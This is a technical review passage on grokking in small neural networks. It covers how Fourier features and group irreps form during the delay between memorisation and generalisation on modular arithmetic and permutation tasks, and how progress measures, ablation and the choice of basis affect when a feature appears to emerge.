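# Staged feature learning in grokking: how early features form and what later replaces them

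## What grokking is and the tasks used to study it

In grokking, a neural network fits its training examples early but generalises only much later, meaning that it then answers correctly on examples outside the training set. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported the pattern in small networks that learned tables of arithmetic, and took the name from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*. The delay is the stretch of training between fitting and generalising. For most of it, the usual curves are nearly flat, because accuracy on the training examples is already perfect and accuracy on the rest barely moves.

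The network's weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets, keep changing during the delay before it generalises. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) computed in advance which part of a network's internal space the final solution would occupy, and found that ordinary networks drift towards it long before they generalise. So something forms during the delay, and researchers can ask what forms first and whether it lasts until the end of training. Most of the detailed answers come from small networks trained on three mathematical tasks, where researchers know a correct algorithm and can look for its parts in the network.

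### The standard experiment

The experiment starts with the full table of results for an operation on a finite set, such as adding two remainders. The researcher randomly picks a fraction of the entries as the training set and uses the rest as the test set. The network has to fill in the missing entries, which Power and colleagues compare to solving a Sudoku. Each element is represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the network isn't told that 12 is next to 13 and has to learn how the elements are related from the equations alone. Because the table is finite, the researcher can also check every held-out pair exactly, which is the reason *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) gives for using this kind of arithmetic.

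The best-known grokking curve comes from division modulo 97. There are 9,312 valid pairs (97 numerators and 96 non-zero denominators), and the network trained on half of them. It was a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models, with about 400,000 weights outside its embedding. It came close to perfect accuracy on the training half in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little generalisation until step 100,000 and approached perfect accuracy only near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues deliberately made this an extreme case by leaving out weight decay, a rule that steadily shrinks all weights, to show how late generalisation can begin.

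The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. When the training set held 25 to 30 per cent of a table of permutations, removing one percentage point of the table lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50 per cent. The time needed to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With much more data, training and held-out accuracy rise nearly together. On some operations, the network did not generalise within the allotted steps. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorised the training set, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

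Later papers define the two moments by thresholds. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) uses the first step at which training accuracy reaches 99 per cent and the first at which test accuracy reaches 90 per cent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the delay as the ratio of the later time to the earlier one, rather than the difference between them. By that measure, the delay in the division run would be roughly 1,000.

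Many of the later experiments use a simpler network than a transformer. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) uses a typical one. Each input symbol enters as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 at that symbol's position. The embedding, a table of weights, turns each one-hot vector into a list of 256 learned numbers. The hidden layer has 128 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The logits are the final scores, one for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score. The encoder is everything up to and including the last hidden layer, and the readout is the final linear layer, which turns hidden activations into logits. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which penalizes wrong answers and also correct ones given with low confidence.

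In addition to this adjustment, weight decay shrinks the weights at every step. With the settings Chughtai and colleagues used, each weight loses a thousandth of its size each time, so a weight that is not adjusted in response to the training examples halves in about 700 steps.

It is not entirely clear whether grokking needs weight decay. The division run above had none, but Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, saw no grokking on modular addition without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions). *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a model simple enough to solve on paper, in which weight decay affects the length of the delay and the accuracy the model can reach, but not whether grokking occurs. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*,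 found that delays in modular addition scale as predicted, roughly as the inverse of the learning rate times the weight decay. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, trained over a thousand small models and found that those with too little weight decay never stopped overfitting. A moderate amount produced grokking, a larger amount made training and test loss fall together, and too much stopped the model from learning anything. The delay therefore depends on the whole training set-up, not just the task.

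### Three tasks

Addition modulo p keeps only the remainder after division by p, as a clock face does with 12. For instance, 3 + 4 gives 2 modulo 5. Researchers usually take p to be a prime number. Nanda and colleagues used p = 113, which gives 12,769 input pairs, and trained on 30 per cent of them. Their networks fitted that portion quickly and generalised after around 10,000 epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training set, which in their set-up was one training step.

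A network learning addition can score above chance on test data before it groks, although descriptions of grokking often put test accuracy "at chance" during this delay. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) compared addition with division and found near-zero test accuracy before grokking only for division. On addition, early accuracy matched the share of test pairs that could be answered by swapping the two numbers and looking up the swapped pair in the training set. Well before it learned to add, the network had apparently learned that the order of the numbers does not matter. The phase that papers label memorisation can therefore already include some general knowledge.

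The second task is composing permutations of five objects. A permutation is a way of rearranging the objects, and there are 120 of them. Together they form a group called S5. A group is a set whose elements can be combined and undone. Carrying out one permutation after another gives another permutation, and the table covers every ordered pair, so it has 14,400 entries. Unlike addition, the operation depends on order. Chughtai and colleagues trained on 40 per cent of this table and saw grokking consistently over 50 random starting points. The remainders modulo p also form a group, which is why one theory covers both tasks.

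The third task, sparse parity, is to determine whether the number of 1s in a few particular positions of a bit string is odd or even. The network has to learn which positions matter. Merrill and colleagues used 40-bit strings with three relevant positions and 1,000 training examples. The bits enter the network directly as +1 or −1, not as one-hot vectors.

There are 9,880 ways to choose three positions out of 40, and in principle about thirty examples are enough to identify the right one. Finding it is hard because, as *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains, the parity of any wrong set of positions has zero correlation with the answer on random strings, even if the set gets two of the three positions right. A learner that tests candidate sets by their accuracy therefore can't tell when it is close. Most of the paper's experiments draw fresh examples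 at every step, so the network has no fixed training set to memorise, and the error stays on a long plateau before it falls. Grokking proper appears in the paper's experiments with small samples. This distinction matters when a parity result is used as evidence about grokking.

### Numbers as points on a circle

A feature is a property of the input that one can read from a network's weights or activations (the numbers its neurons output). In networks that have learned modular addition, the features are positions on circles.

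The numbers 0 to p − 1 can be placed around a circle, with the number a at an angle of 360° × k × a / p. The whole number k is the frequency, which is how many times counting from 0 to p goes round the circle.

In the earlier example, 3 + 4 modulo 5, adding angles on a circle takes the remainder because full turns don't change a position. At frequency 1 each unit is worth 72°, so 3 sits at 216° and 4 at 288°. These angles add up to 504°, which is a full turn plus 144°, the position of 2. At frequency 2 each unit is worth 144°, so 3 sits at 432°, the same point as 72°, and 4 sits at 576°, the same point as 216°. Their sum is 288°, which is the position of 2 at this frequency.

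A network stores the two coordinates of each point, its cosine and sine, and needs a way to add angles with those alone. School trigonometry supplies it:

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B$$

At frequency 2 the example becomes 0.309 × (−0.809) − 0.951 × (−0.588) = 0.309, which is the cosine of 288°. A matching identity gives the sine. Nanda and colleagues took a trained transformer apart and found these steps in it. The embedding holds the cosines and sines, the middle layers combine them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, and the readout gives each candidate answer c a score equal to the cosine of the angle between a + b and c. That cosine is 1 when c is correct and smaller otherwise. For 3 + 4 modulo 5 the scores are:

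| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Both added | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 0.69 higher than the closest wrong answers. With two, it scores 2.5 higher, because numbers close to the answer on one circle are far from it on the other. Additional frequencies are essential for larger p. Modulo 113, a single frequency gives the right answer a lead of only about 0.0015, and a network would need enormous weights to turn that into a confident choice. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

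These are Fourier features, named after the Fourier transform, the standard method for splitting a signal into frequencies. The frequencies a model uses vary from run to run. One model that Pearce and colleagues trained on addition modulo 67 used 4, 5, 7 and 26. According to *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), the same periodic computation can also occupy a small group of neurons or nearly all of them, depending on the learning rule.

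### Irreps, and what "faithful" means

Rotations work for addition because turning by one angle and then another matches adding two remainders. Permutations need larger matrices. An irrep, short for irreducible representation, assigns a matrix to every element of a group in such a way that multiplying two of the matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. "Irreducible" means that the assignment does not break up into smaller ones. For modular addition each irrep is one Fourier frequency, and its matrices are the rotations just described. (Every group also has a trivial irrep, which assigns the number 1 to everything and is useless for computing.)

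S5 has seven irreps, and *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) describes how to build the ones that matter most here. The sign irrep is the simplest after the trivial one. Every permutation can be made by swapping two objects at a time, and the number of swaps for a given permutation is either always even or always odd. The sign irrep assigns the one-by-one matrix +1 to the 60 even permutations and −1 to the 60 odd ones. These matrices multiply correctly because two odd permutations in a row make an even one, just as −1 times −1 is +1.

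A network with just this feature could determine only whether the answer is even or odd. That would rule out half of the 120 candidates, and guessing among the rest would give an accuracy of one in 60.

The standard irrep is built from lists of five coordinates, one for each object. A permutation reorders the coordinates without changing their sum, so a list that sums to zero still sums to zero afterward. The lists that sum to zero form a four-dimensional space, because the first four coordinates determine the fifth. Each of the 120 permutations acts on this space as a different four-by-four matrix.

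An irrep with this last property is called faithful. The standard irrep is faithful, but the sign irrep is not. A faithful irrep is enough for the whole task, and the scoring works much as it did on the circle. Chughtai and colleagues found that their networks multiply the matrices of the two inputs and then score each candidate by a trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the standard irrep, this score is one less than the number of the five objects that end up where they began after applying the two input permutations and then undoing the candidate. The correct answer puts all five back and scores 4, while a candidate that is wrong by a single swap puts three back and scores 2.

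The idea of faithfulness also helps define expressiveness. A later feature is more expressive than an earlier one if it can distinguish inputs that the earlier one cannot. The standard irrep of S5 is more expressive than the sign irrep because it distinguishes all 120 permutations, while the sign irrep only divides them into two classes. The six-dimensional irrep has more dimensions than the standard one but is no more expressive, because both distinguish all 120 permutations.

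On addition modulo a prime, this kind of growth cannot happen from one frequency to another. Every frequency from 1 to p − 1 sends the p numbers to p different points, so each is faithful on its own. Adding frequencies widens the right answer's lead but doesn't let the network distinguish any more numbers. This depends on p being prime. Modulo 6, frequency 3 puts every even number at 0° and every odd number at 180°, which makes it the counterpart of the sign irrep. S5 is therefore the natural place to look for a finer feature replacing a cruder one.

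### What can become of an early feature

An early feature is one that researchers can measure before test accuracy rises. Training may later sharpen it into the final feature. Weight decay may prune it by shrinking its weights towards zero until it no longer affects the output. Another feature may supersede it, so that the network still contains it but no longer relies on it for the task. Or the finished network may rely on it together with other features that form later.

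Test accuracy cannot separate these cases. What can is a series of checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at successive moments of training, together with ablation, which means removing a component and measuring how much performance changes. (Progress measures, quantities that change gradually while test accuracy stays flat, often apply such an ablation at every checkpoint.)

Tracking a feature's size across checkpoints shows whether it was pruned. In a parity task studied by Pearce and colleagues, only three of 30 digits matter. While the model memorised, it had large weights on all the digits. The weights on the 27 irrelevant digits then faded smoothly, and test accuracy jumped when the last of them disappeared. In the parity networks that Merrill and colleagues trained, most of the 1,000 hidden neurons shrank, and by the end six or eight of them determined every prediction. Researchers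 need to measure a feature's absolute size as well as its share of the activations, since the share can fall merely because something else has grown. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) make this point about their own measure of Fourier structure.

If the feature is still there, the next test is to ablate it in the final network. If the answers stay correct, something else is now producing them. Showing that the feature was superseded also requires an earlier checkpoint at which ablating it did harm performance, since otherwise the network may never have relied on it. Reading a feature out of the activations can't replace either ablation. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan fitted a fresh readout to a network's hidden activations during the delay, using only training pairs. It reached 90 per cent test accuracy more than 3,000 steps before the network's own readout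 did, so the information was present before the network made full use of it.

If the final ablation hurts performance, the network still uses the feature. To test whether the feature works alone, one removes everything that arrived later. If the early features still solve the task, training has sharpened them; if they fail or do much worse, others have joined them. In the modulo 67 model of Pearce and colleagues, a group of neurons already cycling at frequency 7 settled into a much cleaner wave around step 45,000, just as test loss improved, which looks like sharpening. One of the S5 networks in Chughtai and colleagues first generalised with the standard irrep, then acquired a five-dimensional irrep around epoch 100,000, after which its loss dropped a second time. That looks like joining, but both cases would still need the ablation to confirm what the curves suggest.

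Whether a later feature has replaced an earlier one or joined it can also depend on what one measures after an ablation. The main S5 network of Chughtai and colleagues ended with both the sign and the standard irrep. Removing the standard irrep raised the average loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 from guessing uniformly among the 120 answers. Removing the sign irrep raised it to only 0.0009. That is several hundred times the original loss, but almost every answer is still correct, because a wrong answer has a loss of at least 0.69 and so at most about one in 770 can be wrong. By accuracy, then, the standard irrep has replaced the sign irrep, but the loss shows that the network still uses both, with the sign irrep making correct answers more confident. Smaller networks sometimes discard the sign irrep late in training, which removes the ambiguity.

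## Measuring features when the correct algorithm is known

When researchers know which algorithm a network eventually learns, they can measure how much of it is present at each training checkpoint. Such measurements are called progress measures, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI models, describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated them most fully. Some progress measures don't require a known algorithm, but the ones designed for modular arithmetic and permutations do, and they show which frequency or irreducible representation is growing or shrinking.

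### Reading a checkpoint

In a network that adds modulo p, each hidden neuron effectively has p weights for the first number, one for each value the number can take. Plotted in order, these weights form a curve, which the discrete Fourier transform splits into cosine and sine waves. For each frequency, the transform multiplies the p weights by the p values of the cosine wave and adds up the products, then does the same with the sine wave. Squaring the two sums, adding the squares and dividing by p/2 gives the squared size of the curve at that frequency. The squared sizes for all frequencies, plus that of the curve's constant part, add up to the sum of the squared weights, so each frequency has a definite share of the total.

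Take an invented neuron in a network that adds modulo 5. There are only two frequencies to check, since k and p − k give the same waves up to a sign. At an early checkpoint, the neuron's weights for the inputs 0 to 4 are 1.50, −0.10, −0.65, −0.65 and −0.10. The cosine wave of frequency 1 has the values 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, and the products add up to about 2.5. The sine products cancel, so the squared size at frequency 1 is 2.5² / 2.5, which is 2.5. At a later checkpoint the weights are 4.00, −2.12, 0.12, 0.12 and −2.12, and the same steps give:

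| | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Squared size at frequency 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Squared size at frequency 2 | 0.625 | 22.5 |
| Share of frequency 1 | 80% | 10% |
| Share of frequency 2 | 20% | 90% |

On a plot of shares, frequency 1 nearly disappears. In fact it is exactly as large as before, and only frequency 2 has changed.

For a whole embedding, one transforms every column in this way and combines the sizes. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size in the final embedding.

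Permutations have no natural order along which to draw a wave, so Chughtai and colleagues use the irrep matrices instead. Each of the 16 positions in the standard irrep's four-by-four matrices gives a list of 120 numbers, one per permutation, and the 16 lists span a 16-dimensional subspace. The standard irrep's share is the fraction of the weights' squared size that lies in this subspace. The sign irrep gives only one list, so its subspace is one-dimensional.

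Larger irreps start with larger shares, because random weights spread evenly over all 120 dimensions. Before training, the sign irrep has a share of about 0.8 per cent, the standard irrep 13 per cent and the six-dimensional irrep 30 per cent. A trained share of 20 per cent would therefore be an increase for the standard irrep but a decrease for the six-dimensional one. In the main S5 network of Chughtai and colleagues, the trained embeddings were 93 per cent standard and 7 per cent sign. The sign irrep's share, though small, was about eight times what random weights would give.

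### Measures of concentration

A spectrum has dozens of entries, and researchers usually condense it into one number per checkpoint. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, is one way of doing so. With the sizes of the n components sorted from smallest to largest as x₁ to xₙ, it is

$$G = \frac{2}{n}\cdot\frac{x_1 + 2x_2 + \dots + n x_n}{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n} - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

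It is 0 when all components are equally large and close to 1 when a few out of many hold almost everything. The sizes here are not squared. For the invented neuron, they are in the ratio 1 to 0.5 at the early checkpoint and 1 to 3 at the later one, so the coefficient rises from 0.17 to 0.25. (With two components it can't exceed 0.5.)

The inverse participation ratio, or IPR, does a similar job. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, took it from physics, where it measures how localised a wave is. Writing the Fourier coefficients of a neuron's weights as w̃_f, with f running from 0 to p − 1, the usual version is

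$$\mathrm{IPR} = \frac{\sum_f |\tilde w_f|^4}{\left(\sum_f |\tilde w_f|^2\right)^2}$$

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a more general form with an adjustable power and averages the ratio over all neurons. A perfect wave scores 1/2 because its coefficients at k and p − k are equally large. Random weights score close to zero when p is large. The invented neuron's score rises from 0.34 to 0.41. Some papers report the reciprocal under the same name, so a lower number in those papers means a more concentrated spectrum.

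Neither measure distinguishes the growth of a new feature from the loss of an old one. For the invented neuron, both measures rose only because frequency 2 grew, but in Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the Gini coefficient rose most sharply while weight decay was removing the remains of memorisation.

A rise in concentration doesn't show that a network is about to generalise, either. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, tested the IPR as an early warning on addition modulo 97. It rose before test accuracy did in nearly every transformer that grokked, but it also rose in all seven that memorised the training set and never generalised. It rose too in all five networks of a simpler type that were trained on random answers, which had no rule to learn. The final value also doesn't show whether generalisation was delayed. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) found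 mean ratios of 0.43 in networks that grokked and 0.53 in networks that learned steadily.

Averages also hide how the neurons differ. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) scores each neuron by dividing its largest Fourier component by its average component. Most neurons scored above 7.5 and the rest below 5. A higher average score can therefore mean that more neurons have become periodic or that the already periodic ones have become more so.

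### Restricted loss, excluded loss and logit similarity

To find out how much a feature contributes to the answers, one has to measure it in the outputs. Restricted loss and excluded loss, which Nanda and colleagues introduced, do this by splitting the logits in two. Let ℓ be the logits for every pair of inputs, and let Pℓ be the part of them that consists of waves in a + b at the key frequencies, meaning the ones that the finished network uses. Then

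$$L_{\text{restricted}} = L(P\ell), \qquad L_{\text{excluded}} = L_{\text{train}}(\ell - P\ell)$$

Restricted loss tracks the growth of the new feature, falling once the key frequencies can produce correct answers by themselves, even if memorisation still causes errors in the network's actual outputs. Excluded loss tracks the decline of the memorising circuit. It measures how well the network answers the training examples with the key frequencies removed, and uses only those examples because a memorising circuit gets no others right. It is low while memorisation is intact and rises as memorisation fades. The method depends on memorised answers being spread across all frequencies, so that removing a few frequencies has little effect on those answers.

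The same split works for any task whose correct rule we can write down. Chughtai and colleagues apply it to the hidden layer of their S5 network, keeping 17 of its 128 dimensions (16 for the standard irrep and one for the sign irrep). *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) studies a parity-like task on pairs of numbers, where the right answers form a checkerboard on a 48 × 48 grid, and separates the checkerboard part of the outputs from the rest.

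Mehendale and Chopra tracked restricted and excluded loss in 29 transformers that grokked. On average, restricted loss completed half its fall 1,966 steps before test accuracy reached 95 per cent, and excluded loss completed half its rise 1,026 steps before that point. The new feature seems to have formed before the old one faded, the order Nanda and colleagues had also described.

Excluded loss is harder to interpret, though. Three thousand steps before the 95 per cent mark, it was already 4.8, slightly worse than the 4.6 from guessing uniformly among 97 answers. It later climbed above 16. A loss that high means the leftover logits strongly favour wrong answers, so most of the climb can't simply measure how much memorisation is left.

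Both measures also rely on hindsight, because the key frequencies come from the finished network. To avoid this for excluded loss, Nanda and colleagues mention computing it for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest value. The problem is serious when studying the history of early features. If a network learns the sign irrep and later discards it, that irrep will not be among the key irreps, so restricted loss will not detect it.

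Logit similarity avoids the problem because researchers can compute it for every irrep at every checkpoint. The trace of an irrep's matrix is called its character, written χ, and an irrep working alone would score candidate c for the inputs a and b by χ(abc⁻¹). Logit similarity is the correlation between these ideal scores and the network's actual logits, over all inputs and candidates:

$$s = \frac{\sum_{a,b,c} \ell(a,b,c)\,\chi(abc^{-1})}{\lVert \ell\rVert\,\lVert \chi\rVert}$$

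At the end of training, the main S5 network of Chughtai and colleagues had a similarity of 0.767 for the standard irrep, 0.509 for the sign irrep and zero for the others. Characters of different irreps are uncorrelated, so the squares of these similarities can be added, and the two irreps together account for 85 per cent of the variation in the logits.

Logit similarity is computed for one irrep at a time, so it can track the growth of a new irrep or the decline of an old one. But like a share, it is relative. The squared similarities can't add up to more than 1, so if the standard irrep's similarity reaches 0.9, the sign irrep's can be at most 0.44. The sign irrep's similarity may fall just because the standard irrep's contribution has grown, even if its own hasn't changed.

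### Why ablation is needed as well

A component can be large without contributing to the network's answers. One of the six frequencies in the embedding of Nanda and colleagues' transformer barely appears in later layers, and the network computes its answers with the other five. When the researchers deleted everything except those five from the logits, the loss fell by 70 per cent, so the deleted components had been making the predictions worse overall.

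Size can be an even more misleading guide to importance in the hidden layer. Chughtai and colleagues split the activity of the neurons devoted to the standard irrep into components. The matrix of the first input accounted for 40 per cent of the variation, that of the second for 37 per cent, and the matrix of their product for only 11 per cent. Deleting the two large components left the loss unchanged, while deleting the small one destroyed the network's performance. The large components are by-products of the multiplication, and the readout uses only the result.

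Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, used ablation to test how a neuron's IPR relates to its role. They trained a network on addition modulo 97, with wrong answers for 35 per cent of the training examples. Without weight decay, the network memorised the wrong answers and still got nearly all test examples right. Its neurons fell into a high-IPR group and a low-IPR group. When the researchers removed neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest IPR, the network stopped reproducing the wrong answers but kept its test accuracy. When they started with the highest IPR, test accuracy declined and the network still reproduced the wrong answers. In this network, then, the high-IPR neurons, which are periodic, implemented modular addition, while the rest stored the memorised wrong answers.

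The same paper also describes networks with batch normalisation, a step that rescales each neuron's output by a learned factor. These networks also stopped reproducing the wrong answers, but they kept their low-ratio neurons, which training had suppressed by giving them small scaling factors. A researcher who looked only at the neurons' input weights would wrongly conclude that the network was still memorising.

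An ablation also needs a criterion for damage, and test accuracy can miss changes in the outputs. Mehendale and Chopra deleted the weaker directions of a weight matrix in their simpler network and counted how many of the 128 had to remain. Keeping the outputs within 10 per cent of their original values took about 122 directions throughout. Keeping the loss of test accuracy to 1 per cent took about 110 around step 12,500, but only 65 by step 20,000. Over that period the right answer's lead over the other answers grew more than fourfold, so more directions could be deleted before any answer changed, even if the solution was no more compact.

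### The choice of basis

All of these measures assume that researchers know which waves to look for. A basis is the set of waves or irreps used to express the weights. For some time, researchers used the wrong basis for modular multiplication.

Multiplication becomes addition if one relabels the numbers. Modulo 5, every non-zero number is a power of 2, since 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³ are 1, 2, 4 and 3. The exponent is the number's discrete logarithm. Multiplying 4 by 3 then means adding their exponents, 2 and 3. The sum is 5, which is equivalent to 1 because the exponents repeat after four steps, so the product is 2¹ = 2. Ordinary multiplication agrees, since 12 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. A network can therefore multiply with the same circles it would use for addition if it places the numbers around them in the order 1, 2, 4, 3.

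Earlier papers transformed the weights with the numbers in their usual order and reported that multiplication, unlike addition, needs all frequencies at once. Nguyen (2026, *The Discrete-Log Clock*) transformed one embedding, trained on multiplication modulo 113, in both the usual order and discrete-log order. In the usual order, the Gini coefficient was 0.07, and none of the 512 neurons had most of its activity at a single frequency. In discrete-log order, the coefficient was 0.58, four frequencies stood out, and 496 neurons had more than 85 per cent of their activity at one frequency. Since the weights were the same in both cases, the earlier finding was a result of the ordering.

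Whether discrete-log order helps depends on the operation. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) found that discrete-log order made the signal for multiplication up to 5.9 times more concentrated, but cut the signal for addition to between a fifth and a third of its value.

Nguyen compared finished networks. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, asked how the basis affects the date at which a feature seems to form. The experiment trained 60 transformers on multiplication, 20 for each of the primes 59, 97 and 113, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. At each checkpoint, Sivasankar averaged every hidden neuron's activity over all inputs with the same answer, which gives one curve per neuron. The transform then shows each neuron's strongest frequency. If m is the largest fraction of neurons that share one, and R the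 number of possible frequencies, the score is

$$\frac{m - 1/R}{1 - 1/R}$$

The score is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when all neurons agree. Sivasankar counts a network as synchronised when the score reaches 0.5, which requires slightly more than half of the neurons to agree.

The comparison changes only the order in which the answers are listed: discrete-log, natural (1, 2, 3 and so on) or random. The discrete-log score reached 0.5 before both of the others in all 60 networks, and in 59 of them when it also had to stay there for 500 steps. For the stricter version, the average dates relative to generalisation (the first checkpoint with 95 per cent test accuracy) were:

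| Prime | Discrete-log order | Natural order |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1,960 steps before (20 of 20 networks) | 2,311 steps after (18 of 20) |
| 97 | 1,237 steps before (19 of 20) | 1,327 steps after (11 of 20) |
| 113 | 405 steps before (20 of 20) | 2,306 steps after (18 of 20) |

When the answers are listed in their natural order, the neurons appear to organise only after the network generalises. When they are listed in discrete-log order, the organisation appears during the delay before generalisation in most networks. This happened in 35 of the 39 networks that synchronised for the moduli 59 and 97, but in only 12 of 20 for 113. The paper does not explain the difference.

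Some of this advantage comes from using a fixed threshold of 0.5. Sivasankar scored 200 untrained networks for each task and found that their scores were already higher in discrete-log order. For modulus 97, the 95th percentile of these scores was 0.24 in discrete-log order and 0.05 in natural order, so the discrete-log score has less far to rise during training to reach 0.5. Scores in the other orders may never reach it, because an artificial layer in which every neuron uses the same frequency typically scores only 0.35 in natural order and 0.40 in random orders.

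The fairer test requires each order's score to rise by the same amount above its own untrained level. With a rise of 0.1, the smallest Sivasankar tried, the discrete-log score still got there before the natural-order score in 16, 19 and 16 of the 20 networks for each prime. So the basis does affect when the structure becomes visible, but the size of the gap in the table depends partly on the threshold.

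Untrained networks also provide a stricter baseline than random noise, which researchers often use. On S5, noise rarely scores above 0.08, but untrained networks reach 0.40, apparently because averaging over answers creates some agreement before any learning. A score of 0.3 is therefore unremarkable for an untrained network, even though it is far above the noise baseline.

Sivasankar repeated the comparison on six groups, with the irreps as the right basis and random orders of the elements as the wrong one. The irreps came first on all six under the fixed threshold. With equal rises, the result held fully on four groups, including S5, and in most of the tests on a fifth. It failed completely on the sixth, D16, the group of rotations and reflections of a regular 16-sided polygon.

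The measure is part of the reason. For groups where the order of multiplication matters, it ranks only irreps with more than one dimension. The D16 networks had about half of their activity in one-dimensional irreps, up from 15 per cent before training, so the score covered only about half of what they had learned. When Sivasankar included those irreps, the comparison shifted in the expected direction, but not by enough to be conclusive.

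Several of the paper's results show that measures of this kind, including its own, can mislead. An earlier version called synchronisation a cause of grokking, based on an experiment that changed the weight decay after synchronisation without manipulating synchronisation itself. Sivasankar withdrew that claim. The earlier version also reasoned that because the measure changed before grokking, it had detected a circuit. But anything that changes while a network is memorising will precede grokking. In all 179 runs that grokked, across multiplication and the six groups, the network fitted its training set before it generalised, and on average it did so even before synchronisation.

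Across runs of the same task, the time of synchronisation was also a poor predictor of the time of grokking, with a rank correlation of only 0.18. It's unclear how much the synchronised neurons contribute to the answers. In one earlier run on addition, removing the layer that Sivasankar measures lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points, while removing any other component lowered it by at least 88.

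### What it takes to date a feature

The step at which a feature seems to appear therefore depends on the chosen basis, threshold and layer as well as on the network. Detecting a feature late is weak evidence that it was absent earlier, because the wrong basis can delay the signal by thousands of steps. If a feature is detected early, untrained networks and networks that never generalise need to be checked for the same signal. Comparing the timing of two measures in the same network is safer than measuring how far one precedes grokking, because memorisation is the same for both measures. Checkpoint spacing also limits precision. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, all of Sivasankar's runs of a given task appeared to finish memorising at the same time.

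Claims that a feature vanished need even more care because they depend heavily on the measure, as the sign irrep of S5 shows. Sivasankar's score excludes this irrep because it is one-dimensional, so the score can detect the standard irrep forming but not the sign irrep disappearing. Logit similarity includes the sign irrep, but a decline in that measure may be only relative. Excluded loss split by irrep, which Chughtai and colleagues plotted for their main network, is more direct because it measures how much deleting only the sign irrep raises the loss at each checkpoint.

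## What the weights contain while the network only memorises

Midway through the delay between memorising and generalising, a network's weights can already contain much of the final algorithm, even though the network does little or no better on unseen pairs than one that has learned nothing general. For addition modulo a prime, researchers know this algorithm in detail, including the individual frequencies it uses, and have recovered a working version from checkpoints that get almost every test pair wrong.

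### Three phases in addition modulo 113

The first detailed timeline comes from Nanda and colleagues, for their transformer with five key frequencies. They divided its training into three phases, mainly by following restricted loss (the loss with only the key frequencies kept) and excluded loss (the training loss with those frequencies removed):

| | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
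|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | stays high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Test loss | stays high | stays high | drops suddenly |

During memorisation, excluded loss falls with training loss, so the network is fitting its training examples without the key frequencies. During circuit formation, training loss stays flat while excluded loss rises. The network still fits the training set, but it relies more and more on the key frequencies to do so. The sum of the squared weights falls at the same time, which Nanda and colleagues take as a sign that weight decay drives the change.

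The generalising circuit, the part of the network that gives correct answers on all pairs, begins to form thousands of epochs before test accuracy improves. It has little visible effect at first because the memorising circuit still distorts the answers to test pairs.

It is less clear how complete the circuit is by epoch 9,400. Nanda and colleagues write that it forms "well before" grokking. But restricted loss keeps falling throughout cleanup, and its curve bends where test loss starts to drop, so the circuit is still getting stronger while test accuracy rises.

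On other tasks the lead can be much shorter. In the checkerboard task of *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, where the network decides whether two numbers have the same parity, restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss, although the delay in one run lasted about 9,000 epochs.

The weights in that run were changing long before the change was visible in restricted loss. At hundreds of points during the delay, the researchers briefly raised or lowered the weight decay in a copy of the network, restored it, and recorded how much earlier or later that copy generalised. Before about epoch 5,000, the size of the change in weight decay had no stable relation to the shift in timing. After about epoch 5,500, with test accuracy still at chance, larger increases consistently brought generalisation forward by more, and larger decreases delayed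 it by more. Networks trained on modular addition went through the same transition. A flat restricted loss means only that the finished circuit doesn't yet work by itself, and the network may still be developing.

### Building an adder from a memorising network

In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Anand Swaroop tested how much of the algorithm is present when memorisation has just finished. Swaroop trained networks with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons on 30 per cent of the table for addition modulo 97, from 15 random starting points. Swaroop saved a checkpoint when training accuracy first reached 99 per cent, at which point test accuracy was 0.00 per cent.

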